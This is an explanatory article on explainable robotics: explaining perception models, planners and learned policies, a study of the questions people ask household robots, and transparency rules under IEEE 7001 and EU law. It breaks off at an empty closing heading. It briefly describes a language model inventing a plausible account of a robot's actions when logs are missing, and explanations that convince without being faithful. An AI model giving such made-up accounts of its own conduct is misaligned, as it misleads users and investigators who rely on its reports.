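# Explaining Robots That Perceive, Plan and Learn: Explainable Planning and Explainable Reinforcement Learning Beside the Explanation of Perception Models

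## What does a robot decide with, and what does it mean to explain a decision?

Explainable robotics is the study of how people can get a robot to explain what it does and why. It draws on three research fields. Most research in explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) deals with perception models, usually neural networks, which turn camera images and other sensor data into labels, positions or maps. Explainable AI planning (XAIP) deals with planners, which are programs that compute a course of action from a description of the task. Explainable reinforcement learning (XRL) deals with behaviour that a program has learned by trial, error and reward. One robot may contain all three kinds of software, but a person standing next to it sees only the machine's overall behaviour.

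Sakai and Nagai (2021) give a household example in their survey, *Explainable Autonomous Robots*. A person asks a robot for a cold carbonated drink, and the robot sets off for the pantry instead of the refrigerator. If the person asks what it is doing, the robot could reply that it is fetching a carbonated drink from the pantry. If the person asks how that will produce a cold drink when the pantry is warm, it could reply that it will pour the drink into a cup and add ice. Sakai and Nagai offer two replies to the question of why it chose the pantry: the person's younger brother drank the one in the refrigerator that morning, or the robot is doing this so that the person can have a cold drink when heading out later.

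### The parts of the robot

The scene would fit many designs. In a common one, the work passes through five parts. A perception model takes in the camera image and outputs labels with positions, usually with a score for how strongly the image supports each label. The robot uses the labels to update its belief, which is its estimate of the state of the world, with probabilities where it is uncertain. Much of the belief concerns things that no current image shows. When the refrigerator door is shut, the robot has to rely on what it recorded at breakfast, when the brother took the last bottle, and on an assumption about whether anyone has restocked the shelf since.

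The planner searches for a sequence of actions that leads from the belief to the goal: drive to the pantry, pick up a bottle, drive to the counter, pour, add ice, hand over the cup. Some of these steps are hard to write as rules. Nobody can list the right finger positions for every bottle, so engineers often leave a step like "pick up a bottle" to a learned policy, which gives an action for every state and which the robot acquired through practice. The policy's output might be to move the gripper two centimetres to the left and close it. A motion controller turns this into motor commands many times a second and corrects for slips and bumps. Then the camera delivers a new image and the cycle starts again.

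*A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2025) lists three systems in which, roughly, a planner composes the high-level behaviour from symbolic actions and a separately learned low-level policy carries out each action. Other robots have no planner or no learned policy, and some recent ones replace the whole chain with a single network.

The answers to the person's questions come from different parts of the robot. The answer to "what?" comes from the current step of the plan, and the answer to "how?" comes from the remaining steps. The mention of the brother comes from the robot's belief and the records behind it, while the mention of a cold drink for later comes from the goal. If the robot drops the bottle, the cause may be in the grasping policy or the motion controller, in which case mentioning the brother won't help explain the drop.

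### States, actions and rewards

Planning and reinforcement learning share a piece of mathematics, the Markov decision process (MDP). Saulières writes it as four items, $\langle S, A, R, p \rangle$:

- $S$ is the set of states. A state describes the situation as far as it matters for the task: where the robot is, where the bottles are, what the gripper holds.
- $A$ is the set of actions.
- $R$ is the reward function. $R(s,a)$ is a number that scores the immediate outcome of taking action $a$ in state $s$.
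- $p$ is the transition function. $p(s' \mid s,a)$ is the probability that the next state is $s'$ if the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$.

"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, not on the path that led there, so the state has to include whatever still matters from the past. In the kitchen, "no drink in the refrigerator" is enough for the robot to choose an action, but to tell the person about the brother it needs a trace, a timestamped record of what it sensed, believed, planned and did.

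A real robot's observations rarely reveal the full state, so its decision problem is modeled as a partially observable MDP (POMDP). The robot's belief is a probability distribution over the states, which it updates after each action and observation.

A plan is a sequence of actions, $\pi = \langle a_1, a_2, \ldots, a_n \rangle$. A policy is a rule that covers every state, written $\pi(s) = a$ if it picks a single action in each state, or $\pi(a \mid s)$ if it assigns a probability to each action. When the bottle slips, a simple plan has no step for the new situation and the robot must plan again, whereas a policy still gives an action, though possibly a bad one. Sakai and Nagai use the two words interchangeably because a robot with a model of its environment can derive a plan from a policy by starting in the present state, applying the policy, predicting the next state and repeating. The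 difference matters more for explanation, because a person can read a plan of six steps but not a rule with an entry for each of several million states. Long plans are hard to read too, and Baier, Keane and colleagues point out in *Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making*, a 2026 overview, that even the simplest kind of planning can produce plans with hundreds or thousands of steps.

The agent in an MDP tries to collect as much reward as possible over time. The Q-value measures how well an action serves that aim. It is the total future reward that the agent expects if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and follows its policy $\pi$ from then on:

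$$Q^{\pi}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\, r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \cdots \mid s_0 = s,\ a_0 = a \,\right]$$

Here $r_0, r_1, \ldots$ are the rewards at successive steps, and $\gamma$, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Q-learning, a standard algorithm, estimates the Q-values of the best possible policy from experience. After each step, in which the agent receives reward $r$ and arrives in state $s'$, it corrects its estimate:

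$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha \left( r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a) \right)$$

Suppose the estimate for closing the gripper is 5. The robot closes it, receives a small penalty for the effort ($r = -1$), and lands in a state whose best action has an estimate of 8. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and a learning rate $\alpha$ of 0.1, the bracket comes to $-1 + 7.2 - 5 = 1.2$, and the estimate rises to 5.12. After many such corrections, the agent picks the action with the highest Q-value. When there are too many states for a table, a neural network approximates the values, and the method is called deep reinforcement learning.

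People usually give a planner a task model, which sets out the possible states, the goal, and the actions with their preconditions, effects and costs. In *Explainable Planning*, Fox, Long and Magazzeni (2017) describe a custom among people who write such models of including what can be done but leaving out how to do it. They credit the planning researcher McDermott with the maxim "axioms, not advice". Much of what an explanation needs is therefore already expressed in terms that a person chose, for example that one action makes possible another, which achieves the goal. Q-learning doesn't use such a model. It learns from sampled states, actions and rewards, and training produces numbers that estimate how much reward to expect but don't show where the reward will come from. Sakai and Nagai write that an agent of this kind can only explain that its action should maximise cumulative reward.

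Planning and reinforcement learning overlap. Model-based reinforcement learning explicitly uses a model of the environment, and Sakai and Nagai regard explaining its decisions as largely the same problem as explaining a planner's.

### What counts as an explanation

*Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), a review of philosophical and psychological work for AI researchers, defines an explanation as an answer to a why-question. It distinguishes this answer from the cognitive process of finding an event's causes and selecting a few of them, and from the social process of conveying those causes to a particular person. For a robot, the cognitive process would mean searching the trace, and the social process would mean choosing words or pictures that this person can use.

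The same review sorts questions by the reasoning they require. A "what" question asks for facts, including inferred ones. A "how" question asks which causes would, if removed, have prevented the event. A "why" question is the hardest, because the answerer must imagine that something had not happened and simulate what would have followed. If the robot would have gone to the refrigerator had the brother left the bottle alone, the brother belongs in the explanation. Sakai and Nagai add that "what" questions hardly arise with a classifier (a perception model that outputs a label), since its user already knows what task it performs. Such questions matter a good deal for robots, which have different bodies from the people around them and share little background knowledge with them.

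"Why" is ambiguous. Both works adopt the philosopher Daniel Dennett's distinction between "how come?" and "what for?". Planets and ball bearings are both spherical, but planets are round only because of physics, while ball bearings are round because a designer wanted them to roll. In the kitchen, the brother is the answer to "how come?" and the cold drink for later is the answer to "what for?". Sakai and Nagai consider the second kind of explanation particularly important for robots. A planner has a stated goal that can supply this explanation. The purpose of a learned policy is less clear, because engineers expressed it in the reward function and the trained policy need not contain a readable version of it.

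Explanations also differ in scope. A local explanation covers one decision, such as why the robot went to the pantry this time. A global explanation covers behaviour across many situations, such as the conditions under which the robot goes to the pantry.

Finally, an explanation can be convincing but wrong. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, a paper on language software, call an explanation plausible if it convinces people and faithful if it accurately reflects the reasoning that produced the output. They illustrate the difference with an imaginary system that is supposed to highlight the words that mattered to a model's answer. It actually highlights random meaningful words when the answer is right and random punctuation marks when the answer is wrong. Users would do better with this system because they would learn to distrust answers with highlighted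 punctuation, but none of the highlights would reflect the model's reasoning. The kitchen robot's explanation could fail in the same way. If an engineer had programmed the robot to start every search in the pantry, the sentence about the brother would be true and would satisfy the person, but it would have nothing to do with why the robot went there.

Jacovi and Goldberg doubt that any explanation can be perfectly faithful, because explanations simplify and so lose information. They ask researchers to measure degrees of faithfulness instead. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still relies on their definition of faithfulness, and adds that researchers assess faithfulness through proxies because they cannot observe a model's decision process directly. A planner's decision process is easier to observe. Fox and colleagues note that most planners make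 each choice by a deterministic and repeatable mechanism, which a programmer, at least, can inspect.

### How the three fields came apart

Programs that explain their advice are older than any of the three fields. In the 1970s researchers built expert systems, which applied rules collected from specialists. *Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, describes how physicians could question one of them, MYCIN, which advised them on infections. When MYCIN asked whether a patient had caught an infection in hospital, the physician could type WHY, and the program displayed the rule that needed the fact. A second WHY moved the explanation up one goal. HOW moved it down towards the evidence, sometimes ending in the reply "You said so", with the number of the question the physician had answered. MYCIN drew these explanations from a history tree, a trace of the goals it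 had pursued and the rules it had tried.

A trace of the program's steps was not enough to explain its decisions. *Explaining and Justifying Expert Consulting Programs* describes how, in the spring of 1979, Swartout had medical students and fellows run a program that recommended doses of the heart drug digitalis, and noted their questions. One wanted to know why the program proposed a temporary reduction. The program could list its steps but could not give the medical reason for them. The programmer had needed to know that reason to write the code, but the code could run without it. Swartout's solution was to have a second program write the first from a model of the medical facts and record each decision along the way. Planning researchers took a related approach, which Baier and colleagues trace to work in the early 1990s that stored a plan together with the reasons it was valid.

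When machine learning took over much of AI, the question of explanation came back in a new form. In May 2017 DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, launched its Explainable AI programme, which ran until 2021 according to XAITK, the website of an explainable-AI toolkit. Baier and colleagues hold that this programme shaped the priorities of the modern field, and that many early advances concerned single-shot decisions, especially those of neural-network classifiers. But Gunning and Aha report in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* that of the eleven teams building explainable systems, five worked only on data analytics (a classification problem), three only on autonomous systems, and three on both, so more than half worked at least partly on sequences of decisions. All the teams worked with machine learning, and Aha remarked in 2018 that the programme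 "could have been called XML rather than XAI". Planning from a given task model was not the focus.

He made the remark to planning researchers, who had by then begun to organise. Fox and colleagues opened their 2017 paper with the DARPA programme. They argued that planning was well placed to meet the same need because it works from models, and they listed six questions a planner should be able to answer. The following June, the workshop *EXplainable AI Planning* (2018) met in Delft at ICAPS, the main international conference on planning and scheduling. Its thirteen papers covered topics ranging from space operations to the moral permissibility of plans.

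Work on explaining reinforcement learning came slightly later, although Baier and colleagues mention an early exception, a method for explaining MDP policies that Khan, Poupart and Black published in 2009. Much of the later work began by applying tools made for classifiers, such as LIME and SHAP, to the networks that choose an agent's actions. These tools estimate how much each input feature contributed to an output. The literature grew fast. Saulières reviews more than 250 papers, with a cutoff of 2024, and draws on twelve earlier surveys that disagree on how to classify the work.

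Baier and colleagues think the methods themselves did not force this separation, since they find none that is in principle unusable in the neighbouring fields. They attribute each field's choice of problems to the information its systems had and to what its practitioners found pressing. Reinforcement learning researchers have put much effort into conveying a whole policy to a person. Planning researchers have put in rather little, although their solutions can be just as complex. Planning researchers have also developed ways to correct a person's mistaken picture of the task, but very few people have tried these on a learned policy.

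## Who asks a robot to explain itself, and what do they ask?

Most work in explainable robotics deals with why-questions. In *What Questions Should Robots Be Able to Answer?*, Wachowiak, Coles and colleagues (2025) asked 100 people what they would ask a household robot. Fewer than one in ten of the 1,893 questions they collected were why-questions.

### A dataset of questions for household robots

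The participants came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Each watched four or five videos and read two text scenarios, drawn at random from 15 videos and 7 texts. The videos were public demonstrations from companies and laboratories such as Google, Physical Intelligence and Figure, cut to about 35 seconds on average. They showed robots folding clothes, filling a dishwasher, cooking shrimp or feeding a cat. In some, a person was controlling the robot remotely. The texts were reports that a robot might give its owner after a day's work, and a few mentioned a failure, such as a broken plate.

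In one prompt, the researchers asked participants for two questions that would make the robot explain what it had done. In another, they asked for two more questions that went beyond the scene. Participants also rated, from 1 to 5, how important it was to them that a robot could answer each question they wrote. The researchers removed 144 of the 2,037 questions they received, mostly commands phrased as questions, such as a request to clean the fridge.

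The first author then sorted the questions without a preset list of categories. He gave each question a short descriptive label, merged related labels into broader themes, and ended up with 12 categories and 70 subcategories. A second person independently coded 96 questions, eight from each category, and agreed with him on 79% of them. Two coders will sometimes agree by luck, so the researchers also computed Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this:

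$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. With equal numbers of questions from 12 categories, $p_e$ is 1/12, or about 0.083, which gives $\kappa = (0.79 - 0.083)/0.917 \approx 0.77$. By the usual convention this is substantial agreement. Some of the disagreements have no right answer, because a person who asks whether the robot can tell them if they are low on forks may be asking about the robot's abilities or about the forks. Only one person coded the other 1,797 questions.

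The table gives each category's share of the questions. Its last column shows where the answer would come from in a robot with a separate perception model, belief, planner and learned policies.

| What the question is about | Share | Where the answer is |
|---|---|---|
| Execution details, e.g. which ingredients went into the salad | 21.4% | The trace of actions and recognised objects |
| Abilities, e.g. whether the robot can also wash the dishes | 12.6% | The task model's list of actions; for learned skills, test results for the policy |
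| How well the task went, e.g. whether the food is safe to eat | 10.7% | The trace and new sensor data, compared with the goal |
| Why, e.g. why the eggs are in the fridge | 9.8% | The goal, the planner and the belief; for a learned step, the policy; for a failure, possibly any part |
| The state of the environment, e.g. what food is in the house | 8.1% | The perception model and the belief |
| Time, e.g. how long tidying took | 6.5% | The times in the trace; for future tasks, the planner's estimates |
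| How the robot knew, e.g. that a dish was dirty | 6.4% | The perception model for objects; the task model or the person's instructions for goals |
| Mental state, e.g. what the robot thinks cleaning a room involves | 6.2% | The belief and the task model; no part for emotions |
| Potential problems, e.g. what happens if it drops something | 6.1% | The planner or the policy, run on an imagined situation |
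| How the robot decided, e.g. which toy goes where | 5.4% | The planner, with the task model's goals and costs; or the policy |
| Future actions, e.g. whether it will dry the dishes next | 4.3% | The rest of the plan |
| Technical details, e.g. how the robot sees | 2.7% | The engineers' documentation; the battery sensor for charge |

An earlier version of the paper gave slightly higher shares for the top three categories: 22.5%, 12.7% and 11.3%.

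Although the first prompt asked for questions that would make the robot explain itself, many participants wanted plain facts. Questions about execution details, the environment and time make up 36% of the total, and a robot with a good trace could look up most of the answers. About 22% are about why the robot did something, how it knew something or how it decided, and these need an explanation. Most of the rest need something else, such as an estimate of whether the robot could do a new task or a standard for judging how well it did the last one.

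Even a factual question can be hard for a robot to answer if it has not observed the relevant facts. Wachowiak and colleagues suggest that a robot may have to do extra exploring, such as checking where objects are, so that it can answer such questions. They think questions about its abilities require either a fixed list or a model that predicts which tasks it can achieve. They also note that people disagree about whether a machine should claim to have feelings, citing a survey by the UK government's AI Security Institute in which 61% of participants thought it wrong for a chatbot to express emotions and 19% thought it acceptable.

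Robots increasingly use a large language model to phrase their answers, which makes missing logs easy to overlook. Wachowiak and colleagues warn that without the right logs, the model may make up a plausible answer unrelated to what the robot did. Sakai and Nagai observe that people hold beliefs about robots, such as "robots do not lie", that change only through experience, so the person may not notice that the answer is made up.

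### Which answers matter most

To compare the importance ratings, the researchers had to allow for the fact that some people rate everything highly and that some scenes provoke weightier questions. They fitted a linear mixed-effects model:

$$\text{importance} \sim \text{category} + (1 \mid \text{participant}) + (1 \mid \text{stimulus})$$

The two terms in brackets give each participant and each scene its own baseline, so the model can estimate the effect of the category separately.

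Participants rated questions about potential problems highest. This category covers hypothetical questions about difficult situations and questions about how the robot ensures it does a task correctly. Questions about how the robot knew something also scored high. Why-questions averaged 0.43 points below potential problems, and only questions about mental states scored lower. No category averaged less than 3.5 out of 5, so even the low-ranking questions mattered to the people who wrote them. But each participant rated only their own questions rather than a common list.

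Sakai and Nagai, by contrast, call why-questions probably the most important kind from a logical point of view. The two findings conflict less than they seem to. Most of the scenes showed robots succeeding at familiar chores, and few people will ask why a robot doing the laundry folds a shirt. Answering "What if you drop it?" also takes much the same reasoning about imagined events as answering "why?", so a developer who drops why-questions because of their low score would still need most of the same methods for the highest-scoring questions.

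Novices asked more about execution details and the environment than experienced users did. The 76 participants who rated their experience with robots at 1 to 3 on a seven-point scale devoted 23.3% of their questions to execution details and 9.8% to the environment, compared with 15.7% and 3.1% for the 24 with higher ratings. The more experienced group devoted a larger share of its questions to potential problems (by 4.6 percentage points) and to how the robot made decisions (by 3.5 points). These differences are tentative because the more experienced group had only 24 people.

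Participants with more positive attitudes to robots tended to rate their questions as more important ($\rho = 0.33$ for personal attitudes, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). Experience had a weaker correlation with the ratings (0.19), which was not statistically significant. Together, attitudes and experience accounted for 14% of the variation in participants' average ratings.

The study has other limits. The participants watched or read about robots on a screen, and none had to live or work with one. A person who meets a robot for the first time may ask what it can do, and after a month may ask only about departures from its routine. All the tasks were domestic, and the people in the videos mostly looked on or received an object. Execution details made up 36% of the questions about the texts but only 16% of those about the videos, where participants could see the details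 for themselves. The overall shares therefore depend partly on the mix of videos and texts. Only 4 of the 100 participants had programmed a robot, and 33 had interacted with one.

### When people want an explanation

The dataset shows what people ask when a researcher requests questions, but not when they would ask unprompted. Earlier, Wachowiak and colleagues categorized the situations in which people demand an explanation from a robot. Often something has gone wrong or something unexpected has happened, as when the robot makes an error, is uncertain, or acts in a clearly suboptimal way.

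*Reasons People Want Explanations After Unrecoverable Pre-Handover Failures* (2020) reports an online experiment on one such error. The 372 participants watched a robot called Baxter fail to hand over a cup, not knowing that the cup was slightly out of reach. Six versions of the scene differed in how the robot attempted the task and in whether it shook its head. To the researchers' surprise, participants thought the robot should explain itself in every version, though the version affected what they wanted to hear. If the robot shook its head without moving its arm, they wanted to know why it had disobeyed, and if it kept moving its arm, they wanted to know what it was trying to do. If it did nothing, they asked about its earlier behaviour.

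*Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots* (2025), a study of kitchen-cleaning robots, found that the more an action surprised people, the more they wanted an explanation. They preferred a short one that gave the robot's intention and the circumstances that led to the action. By that standard, a robot going to the pantry for a cold drink should say that it will add ice and that there are no drinks left in the refrigerator. The researchers wrote one algorithm to identify surprising actions and another to build such explanations. They implemented both for a type of program that stores its beliefs, goals and intentions explicitly, and left tests on physical robots for future work.

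These results help explain why only a modest share of the questions in the dataset are why-questions. A robot may need to explain itself only occasionally, when something surprising has happened, and a set of mostly smooth demonstrations contains few such moments. Testing whether the explanation then helps the person requires different experiments.

### Engineers, investigators and regulators

All these studies concern people who use or watch a robot, but other people have to deal with it too. Suppose the kitchen robot drops the bottle and a visitor slips on the wet floor. The owner will want to know what happened and whether it could happen again. The engineer who has to fix the fault needs the camera image, the label and its score, the output of the grasping policy and the motor commands from that moment. An accident investigator has to reconstruct the order of events, including what the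 visitor did, from whatever the robot stored. A regulator wants to know whether the manufacturer's tests and records show that all robots of that type meet the legal requirements.

A technical standard makes similar distinctions. Winfield, Booth and colleagues (2021) describe the draft in *IEEE P7001* and argue that transparency should be something engineers can measure and test. The draft covers five groups: users, the general public and bystanders, safety certification agencies, incident and accident investigators, and lawyers or expert witnesses. IEEE (2022), the engineers' professional association, published the final version, IEEE 7001-2021, in March 2022. The standard sets out five levels of transparency for each group, from minimally acceptable to stringent, so a manufacturer can decide separately how much to offer each group.

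According to IEEE's *How To Make Autonomous Systems More Transparent and Trustworthy*, users need a simple way to understand what the system is doing and why. People who validate or certify the system need to examine its processes, and investigators need to trace the internal processes that may have led to a malfunction or accident. Only users need the robot itself to explain why it acts as it does. Certifiers and investigators need documents and logs they can interpret with their own tools. How a robot can store a trace that serves several of these groups depends on the design of the whole system.

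### What European law requires

Unlike a voluntary standard, the European Union's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is legally binding on manufacturers. Article 13 covers information for the operators of AI systems, and Article 86 covers explanations for affected people. Both articles apply only to high-risk systems. These are, broadly, systems for sensitive uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment and law enforcement, and AI that is part of certain regulated products.

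Article 13 requires providers to design a high-risk system so that its deployers can interpret its output and use it appropriately. A deployer is a person or organisation that uses the system professionally, so the private owner of a household robot does not count. The provider must also supply instructions that describe the system's purpose, accuracy, limitations and foreseeable risks and, where relevant, explain how to collect and interpret its logs. The instructions must cover the system's ability to supply information that helps explain its output, but only "where applicable". The article mainly imposes a duty to inform, so a manufacturer could comply without building a robot that answers why-questions.

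Article 86 goes further by letting a person demand a clear and meaningful explanation when a deployer relies on the output of an Annex III system to make a decision about them. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision, and an employee can write the explanation. A warehouse worker might invoke the article after a dismissal based on a performance-monitoring system. The article does not cover a drink-fetching robot used at home, because Annex III does not list fetching drinks.

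In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* postponed the AI Act's rules on high-risk systems, including Article 13, because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. These rules now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. The amendments did not change the timetable for the chapter containing Article 86. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* gives 2 August 2026 as the date the Act becomes generally applicable, which formally includes Article 86. But the rules that classify a system as high-risk do not apply until December 2027, so it is doubtful whether anyone can use the Article 86 right before then.

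For most robots, the more important change is that the amendments moved the Machinery Regulation, Regulation (EU) 2023/1230, to a different list in the AI Act. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), by the law firm Cuatrecasas, explains that as a result only a few articles of the Act still apply directly to high-risk AI in machines, and Article 13 is not one of them. Instead, the European Commission has to add the corresponding requirements to the Machinery Regulation through secondary legislation that must apply by 2 August 2028. These include the Act's rules on transparency and automatic logs, but not Article 86. The amendments also narrow the definition of a safety component, and their preamble excludes AI used only for user assistance, performance optimisation or convenience. The model that stops the arm when a person comes close would therefore count as a safety component,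 but the one that chooses between pantry and refrigerator probably would not.

The Machinery Regulation has its own recording rules. It replaces the Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027, according to the machine-safety company IBF Solutions. Annex III of the regulation (not to be confused with Annex III of the AI Act) requires control systems to keep a log of interventions and of the safety software versions uploaded after the sale, for five years after each upload. If a machine has some autonomy and its behaviour is wholly or partly "self-evolving", the regulation's term for machine learning, its software-based safety systems must also record data on their safety-related decisions. The manufacturer must ensure that these data remain available for a year.

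EUROGIP, a French body that works on preventing workplace accidents, notes that no harmonised standards on AI exist yet under the Machinery Regulation, although the regulation's essential health and safety requirements apply in full. Both recording rules require logs but not explanations, such as a record of why the robot went to the pantry. The logs serve only to show a national authority, after a reasoned request, that the machine conforms to the regulation. The rules do not give the visitor who slipped a right to see them.

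## What does an explanation of a perception model show?

Suppose the kitchen robot comes back with a bottle of washing-up liquid. Its trace shows that the perception model labelled the bottle "carbonated drink" with a score of 0.9, and that every later step made sense given that label. The plan and the grasp need no repair, but the engineer has to find out what in the camera image produced the wrong label. It might be the green plastic or the row of drinks beside the bottle, and each cause would need different training images to fix.

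Researchers explain perception models with three main families of methods. A saliency map marks which parts of an input most affected the output. A concept-based explanation also identifies the learned features the network responded to in those parts. A counterfactual input is a changed version of the input that the model labels differently.

### Saliency maps

Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, compute a saliency map from the inside of a convolutional network. Such a network passes an image through layers of filters. Each filter produces a feature map, a coarse grid of numbers that record how strongly the filter responded in each part of the image. Grad-CAM takes the feature maps $A^k$ of the last convolutional layer and the score $y^c$ for a class $c$, and calculates the gradient of the score for each cell, which is how much the score would change if the number in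 that cell rose slightly. The average gradient over the $Z$ cells of a feature map becomes its weight:

$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_i\sum_j \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A_{ij}^k} \qquad\qquad L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Big)$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Take a network with only two feature maps of four cells each. The first filter responds to bottle necks and the second to spray nozzles:

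$$A^1 = \begin{pmatrix} 6 & 0 \\ 4 & 0 \end{pmatrix} \qquad A^2 = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 3 & 2 \end{pmatrix}$$

If the gradients of the "carbonated drink" score are 0.5, 0.3, 0.7 and 0.5 for the cells of $A^1$, its weight is 0.5. If they are −0.2, −0.4, −0.6 and −0.4 for $A^2$, its weight is −0.4. The saliency map is then

$$\mathrm{ReLU}\begin{pmatrix} 3 & -0.4 \\ 0.8 & -0.8 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 0 \\ 0.8 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

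The map, stretched over the photograph, marks the upper left quarter strongly and the lower left quarter weakly. The right half stays blank, although the nozzle filter provided evidence against the label there.

Grad-CAM is fast because it needs one forward pass and part of a backward pass. Its maps are coarse, with 14 × 14 cells for some common networks. Selvaraju and colleagues point out that a map can locate a cat without making clear why the network chose "tiger cat". The method works for any differentiable output, so researchers also apply it to networks that choose actions.

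The other approach needs no access to the network's internals. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, cover random parts of the image with masks $M_1, \ldots, M_N$, run the classifier on each masked copy to get the scores $s_1, \ldots, s_N$, and average the masks, giving more weight to those that left a high score:

$$S(\lambda) \approx \frac{s_1 M_1(\lambda) + s_2 M_2(\lambda) + \cdots + s_N M_N(\lambda)}{p\,N}$$

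Here $M_i(\lambda)$ runs from 0, if mask $i$ covers the pixel $\lambda$, to 1, if it leaves the pixel fully visible, and $p$ is the average of these values. A pixel gets a high value if the score tends to be high when that pixel is visible. In one photograph of a flock of sheep, the classifier also reported a cow, and the map for "cow" marked the black sheep. Petsiuk and colleagues suggest that the training data may have contained few black sheep. An engineer couldn't confirm this from the map, but could check by counting the black sheep in the training data.

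One weakness of masking is that a masked photograph looks unlike anything in the training data. Masks made of single pixels can change the score abruptly, so RISE uses coarse masks with soft edges. Tests that reveal an image bit by bit have a similar problem, because the classifier might label an oval patch on a plain background as a balloon.

### From regions to concepts

A map that marks the front of the bottle leaves open whether the colour or the lettering mattered. Methods that address this build on Layer-wise Relevance Propagation (LRP), which Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, introduced as a way to break a classifier's score down into contributions from single pixels. LRP starts with the output score and divides it among the neurons that fed into it, then divides their shares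 among the neurons below them, and so on down to the pixels. In the basic rule, a neuron $j$ with relevance $R_j$ passes on

$$R_{i \leftarrow j} = \frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_k z_{kj}}\, R_j$$

to neuron $i$, where $z_{ij}$ is the contribution of $i$ to $j$, typically its activation times the connection weight. If $R_j$ is 8 and two neurons contributed 3 and 1, they receive 6 and 2. The total stays the same from layer to layer.

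Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*, treat each filter in the network as a possible concept. To map one filter, they trace only the relevance that passes through it back to the pixels. To find out what the filter responds to, they collect the images in which it was most relevant. Their ordinary attribution map for a northern flicker, a kind of woodpecker, marked mainly the head, as such maps did for almost any bird. The concept maps showed that the dotted texture of the plumage contributed most to the label and that a red spot and black eyes also contributed.

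A person still has to name the concept by looking at the collected images, and a single name may not fit everything a filter responds to. In *Revealing Hidden Context Bias in Segmentation and Object Detection through Concept-specific Explanations*, Dreyer, Achtibat and colleagues (2022) found a filter that responded to the texture of waves. It contributed to detections of boats through the water around them, birds through their feathers and beds through their blankets.

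### Counterfactual inputs

For an image $x$ and a model $f$, a counterfactual input is the closest image that gets a different label:

$$\min_{x'}\ d(x, x') \quad \text{such that} \quad f(x') \neq f(x)$$

The result depends on the distance $d$. If $d$ adds up differences in pixel values, the search often finds noise too faint for a person to see. The engineer then learns that the model is fragile, but not what made it classify the washing-up liquid as a drink. A useful search must consider only changes a person can describe, such as a different cap or an empty shelf, and the edited image must still look like a photograph.

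Dreyer and colleagues made one such change. Their concept maps indicated that an object detector relied on features of dogs to find frisbees. When they painted the dog out of a photograph, the detector missed the frisbee. Removing a whole dog is not the smallest possible change, but it showed that this detection depended on the dog. The effect was usually weaker. Across many images, switching off the dog filters lowered the frisbee score by about 6% if a dog was present and barely changed it if not.

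The same dependence appeared between surfboards and people. Switching off the person filters affected surfboard detections more than switching off the surfboard filters affected detections of people. The training data may explain this, because 97% of surfboards appeared with a person but only 5% of people appeared with a surfboard. An engineer who wanted a robot to find surfboards in a garage would know to add training photographs of surfboards without people.

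### Boxes, segmented scenes and point clouds

A robot that has to grasp a bottle needs its position as well as its label. Object detectors therefore output boxes, each with class probabilities and often an "objectness" score for whether the box contains anything at all. Petsiuk, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Black-box Explanation of Object Detectors via Saliency Maps*, adapted random masking to this kind of output in a method called D-RISE. After each masking they look for the new box that best matches the original one, and measure the match as a product:

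$$s = \mathrm{IoU} \times \text{class similarity} \times \text{objectness}$$

IoU, intersection over union, is the area the two boxes share divided by the area they cover together. A mask that leaves a box with an IoU of 0.8, a class similarity of 0.9 and an objectness of 0.5 gets a weight of 0.36. A mask can therefore get a low weight because it shifted the box, even if the label stayed the same.

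The target box does not have to come from the detector. An engineer can draw one around a bottle that the robot missed and ask which parts of the image would have supported that detection. D-RISE also revealed evidence outside the boxes, such as ski poles that helped the detector find skis and a tap that helped it find a sink.

A segmentation model assigns a class to every pixel, so the engineer must choose which of these outputs to explain. Dreyer and colleagues add up the relevance for a chosen region, for example a whole bus or only its wheels. The resulting map often looks much like the segmented shape, in which case the engineer learns little from it. This was one of their reasons for turning to explanations based on concepts.

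A lidar scanner measures distances with laser pulses and produces a cloud of points in space. *OccAM's Laser* (2022) describes a method that hides points instead of pixels and gives each detected object its own map. The map shows how much each point influenced the object's predicted class and location. Earlier methods for point clouds dealt only with classification.

### Video

Robots receive a stream of images, so the speed of an explanation method matters. With 5,000 masks on a data-centre graphics card, D-RISE took about 70 seconds per image for one detector and 170 seconds for another. At 30 frames a second, explaining one second of video would take at least 35 minutes. Grad-CAM and LRP need far less computation.

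A method that explains each frame separately can produce inconsistent maps. The marked region can jump from a bottle's cap to its base while the model's label for the object stays the same. The model may have used different evidence in the two frames, or the jump may come from the explanation method, since random masks give a slightly different map on every run. The engineer can check by explaining the same frame several times. If the map changes as much between runs as it does between frames, the engineer can't conclude anything about the model from the jump. Averaging the maps over several frames would make them steadier, but it could also hide a single frame in which the model misread the scene.

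### Tests with randomised networks

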